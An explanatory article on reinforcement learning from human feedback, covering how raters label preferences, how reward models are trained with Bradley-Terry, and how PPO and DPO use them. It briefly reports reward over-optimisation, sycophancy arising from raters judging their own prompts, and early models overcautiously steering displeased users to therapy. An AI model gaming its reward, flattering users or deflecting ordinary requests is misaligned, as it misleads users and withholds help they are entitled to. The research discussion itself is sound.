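# Human preference labelling as a training signal for AI: raters, reward models and the data-labelling industry

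## What is a preference label, and why train a model on one?

A preference label is a recorded judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another. AI developers pay people to make thousands of these judgements, train one model to predict them, and use its scores to change how another model behaves. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used it in 2022 to turn a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions, and large developers still collect human preferences in 2026. The people who make the judgements are called raters, though job adverts tend to call them "AI trainers", a title that also covers people who write training material.

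Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, suitable for a ten-year-old. One response gives the correct physics in textbook vocabulary. The other is shorter and plainer but leaves something out. A rater reads both and picks the second. The training record holds the prompt, the two responses and a mark on the preferred one. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes the same format for customers tuning Google's models. The record doesn't include the rater's reason, and the mark doesn't mean that the chosen response is good. Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown. Both responses might be wrong, and a model can still learn something from the pair.

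### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, to improve its predictions. When someone types a prompt, the model generates a response by picking one likely token after another.

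A model that is good at predicting text is not necessarily good at helping users. Someone who types a question wants an answer, but questions on the web often appear in lists of other questions, so a pure predictor may well continue the list. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from this mismatch between predicting the next token on a web page and doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely. Developers try to close the gap through post-training, which is all the training that follows the first pass over large amounts of text and shapes how the model behaves.

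Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model makes an attempt and receives a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule for producing responses to prompts. This method needs a source for the reward. In chess, the result of the game provides it, but a letter of condolence has no equivalent result.

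### Why not write a formula for quality?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to express "clean" or "scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings. A simple approximation is easy to write, but a robot that maximises it often does something nobody wanted.

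Researchers who work on text had their own stand-in for human judgement, ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with raters' choices. When both summaries came from models that had learned by imitation, ROUGE picked the one raters preferred about 57% of the time, slightly better than chance. When the summaries came from the team's better model, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance. ROUGE therefore couldn't help choose between good summaries, which are what training is supposed to produce.

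The obvious alternative is to pay people to write excellent answers and train the model to imitate them. This works up to a point, and RLHF usually starts with it. But Stiennon and colleagues noted that the imitation objective doesn't distinguish between important errors, such as invented facts, and trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also trains the model to copy the weak examples in the data along with the strong ones. And people can't demonstrate some tasks at all. Christiano and colleagues had in mind a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body. No one knows how to steer such a robot through a somersault, but anyone can see whether it has landed on its feet.

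The method relies on the fact that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert counts this among the core intuitions for why preference data works so well. It is a rule of thumb and has limits. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues were already asking what to do about tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output.

A rater could score each response out of ten instead of comparing two. However, the psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people discriminate between two things more reliably than they assign an absolute value to one, and Christiano and colleagues likewise found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In their simulated robotics tasks, a model that learned from comparisons did much better than one that learned from scores, but in Atari games neither was consistently better.

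*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same choice on legal work. The researchers took 30 realistic legal tasks and had a language model write answers to each at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys then judged the answers in two ways, by picking the better of two and by scoring single answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that task. Pooled over each task, the comparisons recovered the intended order almost perfectly (a mean rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect), while the rubric scores barely tracked it (0.15). The comparisons also took less than half the time. The researchers set the intended order through their prompts, so the result depends on how well those prompts produced better and worse work; a lawyer with over 30 years of practice vetted the approach. Taken one at a time, comparisons matched the intended order 67%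 of the time, against 54% for rubric scores. The 0.91 correlation comes from combining about 50 comparisons per task, so a preference label is best thought of as a noisy measurement that is useful in bulk.

### The three stages of RLHF

The standard recipe has three stages, and the version that Ouyang and colleagues used at OpenAI is the usual reference.

1. **Demonstrations.** Raters write good responses to a set of prompts, about 13,000 in this case, and the developer trains the language model to imitate them. This gives a policy that at least attempts what the prompt asks.
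2. **Comparisons.** The model produces several responses to the same prompt, and a rater ranks them. OpenAI showed its raters between four and nine responses at a time, because one ranking yields many pairs: nine responses make 36. Rankings for 33,000 prompts then served to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Training adjusts it until the response that raters preferred tends to get the higher score.
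3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy answers new prompts, 31,000 of them here, with no human labels at all. The reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well.

Developers use a reward model because reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than people could judge. Christiano and colleagues wrote of systems that require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Once trained on a modest number of human judgements, a reward model can score any number of machine attempts. However, the policy then trains against a prediction of what raters would say, and that prediction can be wrong.

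Developers take two precautions against that. One is the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. This keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. If the penalty is too weak, the policy can reach over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. The other precaution is to collect new comparisons of the newest policy's responses, train a new reward model on them, and repeat the third stage. Labels on responses from the current model or a recent version of it are called on-policy data. OpenAI did only a little of this repeated collection for its 2022 models, and most of its comparisons covered responses from policies trained by imitation.

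### From a backflip to InstructGPT

Modern RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games rather than language, in 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took a contractor three to five seconds on average. A reward model learned from these choices while the policy trained against it. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with access to the true reward function. The Atari results were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge.

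In the best-remembered experiment, the team took under an hour and 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. No one had a reward function for this, and it is not clear how anyone would write one. The team members gave the feedback themselves rather than using contractors, so the raters were unusually well informed. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the systems did. For an Atari game, the team estimated the human labour at about $36 (five hours at the US minimum wage) and the computing at about $25.

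In the same experiments, when the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and rallied forever. This early result still supports using on-policy data, because as the policy changes, it does things that no rater has yet judged.

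Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a practical language task, summarising Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 comparisons and used them to train models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to those written by the people who had posted 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43%. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training at 6.7 billion parameters. After the team corrected for length, raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, and the team acknowledged that it had not put equal effort into collecting high-quality demonstrations to see how well imitation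 would do with the same budget.

Ouyang and colleagues described the InstructGPT family of models in 2022. Earlier projects had trained models for one task at a time, but InstructGPT covered whatever customers typed into OpenAI's system, including requests for stories, answers to questions, brainstorming and rewriting. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, and chose them with a screening test. Raters preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, which has 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples.

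The raters were judging how well the models followed instructions, which GPT-3 had never been trained to do, so the result doesn't show that the smaller model was cleverer. Preference labels also account for only part of the improvement. Plain GPT-3 ranked lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a good prompt, the model trained on demonstrations, and then the models trained on comparisons as well. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the result didn't just reflect the tastes of the original 40. InstructGPT also improved in ways that aren't a matter of taste. On tasks where the response should stick to a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.

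### Preference labels in 2026

In 2022 human preference was the main signal for this kind of training, but today it is one of several. In AI feedback, a model produces the preference labels or scores instead of a person. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer matches the known solution. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that people or models write for one task. An LLM judge (a language model that assesses other models' outputs) grades the response against each criterion and combines the grades into a reward.

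Each of these makes up for a weakness in another. *RubricHub* (2026) recounts that verifiable rewards gave developers an objective signal, but only for tasks with a clear right answer, and that rubrics then extended reinforcement learning to open-ended work. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), training with rubrics depends strongly on the quality of the grader. Yang and colleagues describe preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

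Developers still use human preference labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes engaging workers through data platforms for "preference selection", alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the data used in post-training, and Google (2026) repeated the same sentence almost word for word in a July summary of Gemini's training data. The developers don't publish how much of this data they use or how much it matters, and Lambert, who has bought such data and writes about the trade in detail, treats the balance between human and AI preference labels in the latest models as unknown.

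## What does a rater do when scoring an answer?

Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that how developers collect their labels is one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. The fullest public record comes from NVIDIA, a chip maker that also trains language models and has released a series of preference datasets called HelpSteer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which holds about 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. It also includes the guidelines the raters followed, so we can follow a task step by step.

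### One task from start to finish

Suppose a user asks, "How long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge? I'm making lunches for the week." The first response reads, in full, "About a week, peeled or unpeeled." The second is a friendly paragraph that congratulates the user on planning ahead, says the eggs keep for four weeks, and adds tips on storing and peeling them.

The rater first decides whether the prompt belongs in the project. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, raters flag and skip a prompt if it contains someone's personal details, needs internet access, asks for medical, legal or financial advice, or requests something unsafe. The user's purpose makes no difference, so raters also skip a novelist's question about what goes into a character's makeshift bomb. A reward model trained only on this data therefore learns from almost no human judgements about medical or legal advice.

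The rater then checks the facts, using a search engine if needed but not a chatbot. A quick search shows that boiled eggs keep for about a week and that the four-week figure is for raw ones. The rater next scores each response from 1 to 5 on five attributes: correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. A 5 for verbosity means only that the response is long for what the prompt asked. The rater also ticks boxes for particular faults, such as incorrect information or an unwarranted refusal. The first egg response might get 4 for helpfulness and the second 2.

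The rater then compares the two responses on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no midpoint but with a separate option for "neither response is valid". The rater weighs overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and uses length and complexity only to break ties. The second response's warmth therefore can't make up for its wrong answer to the one thing the user asked, and a gap of two points in helpfulness justifies "much better". If the second response had given the right figure, the choice would have depended on tone and length, and raters might have disagreed about whether the tips were useful or padding. The guidelines reserve "slightly better" for cases like this, and a rater who finds the responses equally good should lean towards the shorter one.

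Raters judge errors by their effect rather than their number. In one example from the guidelines, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. A response that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong ranks above one that gets only the team wrong.

Finally, the rater writes a justification of one or two sentences. In this example, the rater might write, "Response 1 is much better than Response 2. Response 2 gives the storage time for raw eggs, so its main claim is wrong." Wang and colleagues searched these justifications for keywords and found that about half mentioned correctness, about half clarity, and just under a third length.

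Three to five raters do all this independently. Suppose four of them score the egg pair −3, −3, −2 and +1, where negative numbers favour the first response. The NVIDIA team keeps the three scores that lie closest together and discards the pair if those three span more than two points. Otherwise, it averages them and rounds the result. Here it drops the +1 and the final score is −3. The rater who gave the +1 may have skipped the search or may just have liked the tips. The team also removes any pair that even one rater called invalid, and doesn't train on pairs that average out to zero.

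This filtering removes a lot of data. For the previous edition, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, dropped 10% of tasks because the labels were too far apart. In one of their examples, four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, and even the closest three scores spanned four points. The team also excluded from training the 22% of remaining pairs whose scores averaged to zero. The remaining labels look far more consistent than the raw ones, partly because the team removed the pairs people disagree about, so a reward model trained on them learns little about contested cases.

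Some raters do work other than comparing answers. Khaleda Khan, a Canadian journalist, spent six months training the Grok chatbot at Elon Musk's company xAI. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, Khan described the job as "being an editor of a robot". Khan corrected transcriptions, flagged unnatural phrasing and tone, and, when the model made up facts, traced how it had arrived at its answer.

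### What developers tell raters to value

In 2022, OpenAI instructed InstructGPT's raters to judge whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. These goals often conflict. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first when labelling the training data the reward model learned from. In the final evaluations of the policy, raters instead put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said were what they really cared about. Doing the same in training would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, and they left that for later work.

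Under the evaluation instructions, raters were to favour the more truthful and harmless response unless the other was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not a high-stakes one such as therapy or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. The team had earlier asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the text. Raters instead answered narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content.

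Anthropic took a looser approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean, and hoped that variety and numbers would help as much as intensive checking. They told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Raters working this way could easily have picked the friendlier egg answer.

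To collect data on harmlessness, Anthropic's raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and then picked the *more* harmful of two responses. This was a good way to find failures, but the model learned from the labels only what to avoid. Because each conversation continued from the worse response, the data also contained few examples of a difficult conversation going well. Some early models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to training too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and advised others to have raters choose the better response instead.

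### What each format keeps and loses

| Format | What the label keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Which response is better | By how much, and whether either is any good |
| Ranking of several | An order, and many pairs from one reading | The size of the gaps |
| 1–5 rating of one response | A rough level of quality | Differences between responses with the same score |
| 5-point comparative scale | Direction, strength and ties | Weak preferences that raters record as ties |
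| 8-point comparative scale | Direction and strength | Real ties, which turn into guesses |
| Scores per attribute | Which qualities are strong or weak | How to trade them off, unless there is an overall score too |
| Thumbs up or down | A real user's verdict on one response | The alternative, the reason, and the views of users who don't click |

NVIDIA collected both ratings and comparisons of the same responses for HelpSteer2. The two usually agreed, but when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues also converted ratings into comparisons, and in early experiments these were weaker training data than comparisons that raters had made directly.

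Teams disagree about whether to let raters declare ties. InstructGPT's raters scored each response from 1 to 7, answered the yes-or-no questions and then ranked the whole set, and the instructions encouraged ties. Ouyang and colleagues then dropped the tied pairs before training. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA offered no tie option, to stop raters from avoiding a choice and make them look for small differences. Some raters still wrote in their justifications that the two responses were equal. A forced choice between equal responses is close to random, but with several raters per pair the choices tend to cancel out, and an average score of zero shows the tie.

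Developers often discard the strength of a rater's preference. Anthropic's raters could say how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. Lambert notes that other projects also reduce graded choices to a binary label. This loses useful information, though perhaps not much. When the HelpSteer2 team gave strong preferences more weight in training, the reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses, compared with 91.5% with binary labels. A different method of using the strengths gave no gain.

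The recorded strength of a preference also depends on the rater. In HelpSteer3, raters hired through the vendor Scale AI mostly gave firm judgements, while those from a second vendor, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their raters differently, but Translated's raters also worked on different, possibly easier, prompts.

Raters sometimes agree more when they judge items one at a time than when they compare them. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five people judged AI-generated videos, and agreement was 77% when they passed or failed single videos, against 55% when they chose between two. This seems to conflict with the legal experiment by Yang and colleagues, where comparisons did much better than rubric scores. The difference is probably that the video raters answered narrow questions, such as whether a body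 was deformed or the motion was physically plausible. Spotting a fault like that is easier than deciding which of two similar videos is better. However, pass/fail labels can't be used to rank the videos that pass.

Ordinary users also supply labels, and they have an advantage over paid raters because they know what they wanted. Some chatbots occasionally show two responses and ask which is better, and many have thumbs up and down buttons. According to Lambert, some companies train on these choices and others only use them to compare models. A thumbs up or down rates a single response, so it doesn't fit the usual comparison-based training, though researchers have designed algorithms that can learn from such ratings.

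### Conversations, and who should judge them

In Anthropic's 2022 interface, the rater typed a message, saw two responses, picked one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, each of which can become a training example with the earlier turns as context.

NVIDIA's raters judged only the last response in conversations that other people had started. The team replaced the chatbot's earlier turns with text from other models to keep ChatGPT's writing out of the data. As a result, users occasionally seem to reply to something the chatbot never wrote, but such cases were rare in the hundred or so conversations the team read beforehand.

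These designs differ on whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers. The writer knows what the prompt meant, whereas InstructGPT's raters mostly judged strangers' prompts and had to infer the intention, skipping any prompt that was too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that raters might misread what the user wanted. But people who judge answers to their own questions may reward a response for agreeing with them, which trains the model in sycophancy (flattering users or going along with their beliefs at the expense of truth). Lambert, who credits the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman with inspiring the question, treats it as open. Separating the two roles is also impractical in a live conversation, which can't continue until someone has picked a response.

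### Why labels should come from the current model

The responses in HelpSteer3 came from 17 different models. This makes the dataset useful to many people but not ideal for any one of them, because most developers want on-policy data, meaning responses from the model they are training. If the current policy always gets the egg question right, more labels marking down the four-week answer won't make the reward model more useful. The reward model needs comparisons between two correct answers, because those are the answers it will score in training.

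The best-known test of whether fresh labels help comes from Anthropic. For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues retrained their models roughly weekly on the latest labels and gave raters the new versions. They then compared policies trained on two sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the original model. The other was split evenly among the original model, a version that generated many responses and showed raters the ones a reward model scored highest, and the regularly updated models. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed set. That set was also more varied, so the improvement could have come from variety, fresh labels or both. Lambert says the need for on-policy data, meaning responses from the model being trained, is not well documented, although common practice and some later research support it.

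New labels get harder to learn from as models improve. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted 74% of raters' choices between the original model's responses, but only 67% of their choices between the updated models' responses. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's responses more alike, so raters have fewer differences to judge. Anthropic partly addressed this by serving several versions of the model at once.

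### Checking the raters

Quality control starts with hiring. Ouyang and colleagues gave prospective InstructGPT raters four tests. Candidates flagged sensitive texts and ranked responses, and the team looked for about 75% agreement with its own judgements on both tasks. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which had to average about 6 out of 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The team trained the successful candidates and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It's not clear that the screening made the labels more consistent, since a second group that skipped it agreed with one another slightly more often, but the tests were also meant to find people who would notice harmful content.

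For its specialist tasks, HelpSteer3 chose raters with a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for other languages. About 20 people had produced some 80% of Anthropic's early data, and Bai and colleagues decided whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. When the researchers later compared the raters' choices with their own, the two matched rather poorly.

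During the work, managers can slip in pairs with a known answer and retrain or remove raters who keep getting them wrong. The egg pair would make a good hidden test, but two correct answers that differ in tone would not, because there is no known right choice. Managers can also give the same item to several raters and compare their labels. This works even for pairs without a known answer, but it can make a rater with unusual taste look careless. A reviewer who rereads the finished work can tell unusual taste from carelessness, especially if the rater wrote a justification. For the first HelpSteer dataset, in 2023, NVIDIA required raters to complete a training course and trial assignments before joining, and then added manual reviews to its automated checks.

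These checks don't show whether a rater read the whole response. To study how people read the responses, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, so that 300 online participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Participants often decided before they finished reading, and skipped more of the response they rejected. They reread text in 54% of trials, most often in the response they chose. Raters tended to agree more when they reread text, and less when they moved back and forth between the two responses.

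Reading through a moving window is slow and unnatural, so raters may skip more or less in their ordinary work. Raters who read less of the text didn't disagree more often, which suggests skimming is often harmless. But if several raters all stop before the last paragraph, they can all miss a mistake in it and still agree with one another. De Langis and colleagues suggest adding comprehension questions about the later parts of each response.

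## How do comparisons become a reward model?

After filtering, a developer has thousands of preference labels, but reinforcement learning needs a score for a single response. To turn these labels into scores, developers have to assume how the two are related. The usual assumption comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

### From choices to scores

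The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores sets the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model's scores are close to arbitrary at first. Training improves them by checking what probability they gave to each choice that raters actually made. The penalty for each label, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

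loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores the short, correct egg answer 1.2 and the friendly, wrong one 0.2, the gap is 1, which gives a predicted probability of 0.731 that a rater prefers the correct answer. If the rater does prefer it, the loss is 0.313. If the rater picks the friendly answer, which had a predicted probability of only 0.269, the loss is 1.313.

The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. The strength of the push is one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The model therefore changes much less when it already predicted the label.

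Suppose ten raters judge the same pair and split 7 to 3. The total loss is lowest when the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 70%, which means a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A wider gap would reduce the loss on the seven majority labels but increase the loss on the three minority labels by more. Even at the best gap, the average loss is 0.61, not far below the 0.69 from giving each option a probability of 50%. A model that gives the same answer each time can predict at most seven of these ten labels correctly, so disagreement among raters limits a reward model's accuracy however good the model is.

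If all ten raters had agreed, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, so no finite gap would be best. Many datasets hold one final label per pair, which makes every pair look unanimous. In practice the scores don't grow without limit, partly because the same parameters have to fit thousands of pairs, including similar pairs with opposite labels. Developers also tend to stop after a single pass through the data. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) question that habit in *RewardBench 2*, reporting that eight of the 18 best reward models they trained had made two passes.

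Bradley-Terry also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the score gaps add up, and the model has to predict that raters prefer A to C 84% of the time. Real raters might choose A over C at a different rate. They could even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

### Why only differences between scores mean anything

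Adding 100 to the scores of both egg answers doesn't change the formula's result, because the gap is still 1. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward models that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy.

A score of 1.2 for an answer about eggs and 3.5 for a poem therefore doesn't mean that the poem is better, or even that it is good. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero, which makes training steadier but doesn't give zero any meaning. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the lack of an absolute scale as a central weakness of the usual method, because a company that wants to block bad responses has no principled place to set the threshold. When two responses answer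 the same prompt, the gap between their scores predicts how raters' preferences will split. A gap of 0.85 predicts a 70–30 split in favour of the higher-scoring response.

### The network and its data

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. In an ordinary language model, the last layer turns the network's internal summary of the text so far, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, into probabilities for the next token. The developer replaces it with a layer that multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a single score. The network processes the prompt and the response together, and the new layer computes the score from the summary at the last token, which covers the whole text.

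During training, the network scores the two responses separately, and only the loss function compares the scores. The trained model can therefore score a single response on its own.

The choice of starting model has a large effect on the reward model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several starting points and found that those built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that is strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than reward models ten times larger built on Llama 3.1. One public collection of training data helped more with safety and another with factual accuracy, and combining the two worked better than using either alone for every starting model.

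When raters rank several responses, the simplest approach is to break the ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Each response then appears in several pairs. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, memorising the training examples and doing worse on new ones. OpenAI fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also reduced computation because the network reads each response in a ranking of nine once instead of eight times.

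The alternative is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the responses, then the best of the rest, and so on. With scores of 1.2, 0.2 and 0, the first response has a 60% chance of coming top, and the second then has a 55% chance of beating the third, so the whole ranking has a 33% chance. With two responses, the model is the same as Bradley-Terry.

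Public datasets range from tens of thousands of comparisons to tens of millions. The Chinese developer Skywork trained a widely used 2024 reward model on 80,000 pairs, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). The preference mixture for the open Tulu 3 models has 273,000. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports 40 million in the preference set behind Skywork's second series, far too many for people to have judged individually. Many public collections mix human labels with labels from models or automatic checks, so a dataset's size is not a measure of how much human judgement went into it.

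Reward models tend to be only modestly accurate on comparisons they weren't trained on. Anthropic's scored 67% to 74% in 2022. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on Anthropic's public data from that project. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the models were also given four measurements of each response (its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt), the best reached 0.84. The labels therefore contained patterns that the models hadn't learned from the text alone, and inconsistent raters were not the only cause of the low scores.

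### What the score is for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change. The drawback is the extra computation, since a best-of-16 system has to write 16 responses for every one it delivers. Each additional response also tends to help less. In a dialogue experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, quality stopped improving at about 128 responses. With some reward models, accuracy even falls as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly.

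Reinforcement learning pays the cost during training instead. The policy writes a response, and the algorithm rewards it with the following quantity:

r(x, y) − β log( policy(y|x) / reference(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. Policy(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes y in reply to x. Reference(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. The developer chooses β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty.

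Suppose a response scores 2.0 and the policy is 20 times more likely than the reference model to write it. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.05 the penalty is 0.15 and the final reward is 1.85. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 and the final reward is 0.5. Small changes add up over a long response. If the policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times more likely, and the penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.49.

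A response that the policy has made *less* likely than before gets a small bonus instead. But the penalty is never negative when averaged over the policy's own responses. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which gives the KL penalty its name. The penalty limits over-optimisation and, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, also stops the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

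Training usually uses proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the two egg answers, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, were the only possible responses and the reference model wrote each half the time. The best policy would write the correct one 73% of the time with β = 1, and 98% of the time with β = 0.25.

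### Training without a separate reward model

PPO requires the developer to train a reward model first and then generate new responses throughout training, and the process can be unstable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference labels. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the formula for the best policy.

That formula gives the best policy for any set of scores. It can also be turned round to give the scores for which a particular policy would be best:

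r(x, y) = β log( policy(y|x) / reference(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible response to the prompt, which nobody can do. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels out. What remains is a prediction of the rater's choice that contains no reward model at all:

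P(chosen preferred) = σ( β log( policy(chosen) / reference(chosen) ) − β log( policy(rejected) / reference(rejected) ) )

The loss is again the negative logarithm of this probability. At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the prediction rises to 53% and the loss falls to 0.626. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. When the team removed that weighting, the language model could degenerate.

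DPO did well in the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. Later results are closer. Malik and colleagues started from a Tulu 3 model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A DPO version trained on the same preference data as their reward models reached 60.3. PPO with most reasonable reward models scored about the same, and the best run was slightly ahead.

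DPO's simplicity has drawbacks. Its basic form learns from a fixed set of responses, so the labels become less on-policy as the model changes, unless the developer pauses training to collect more. DPO also needs a labelled pair for each prompt, whereas PPO can train on prompts that no rater has seen. And because the DPO loss depends only on a difference between the preferred and rejected responses, training can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls faster.

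DPO also leaves the developer without a separate reward model. Oprea and Bâra list the advantages of having one: it can rerank responses, filter data and serve several projects, and an auditor can examine it independently of the policy. Anyone with both a DPO-trained model and its reference model can still calculate implicit scores from the formula above. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used test of reward models, included such scores on its leaderboard.

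### How good are reward models?

The pairs in *RewardBench* covered chat, reasoning and safety, but the test soon became less informative. Some training data overlapped with the test, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* notes that Skywork had to remove 4,957 pairs from its dataset for this reason. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, higher *RewardBench* scores were associated with poorer results after training.

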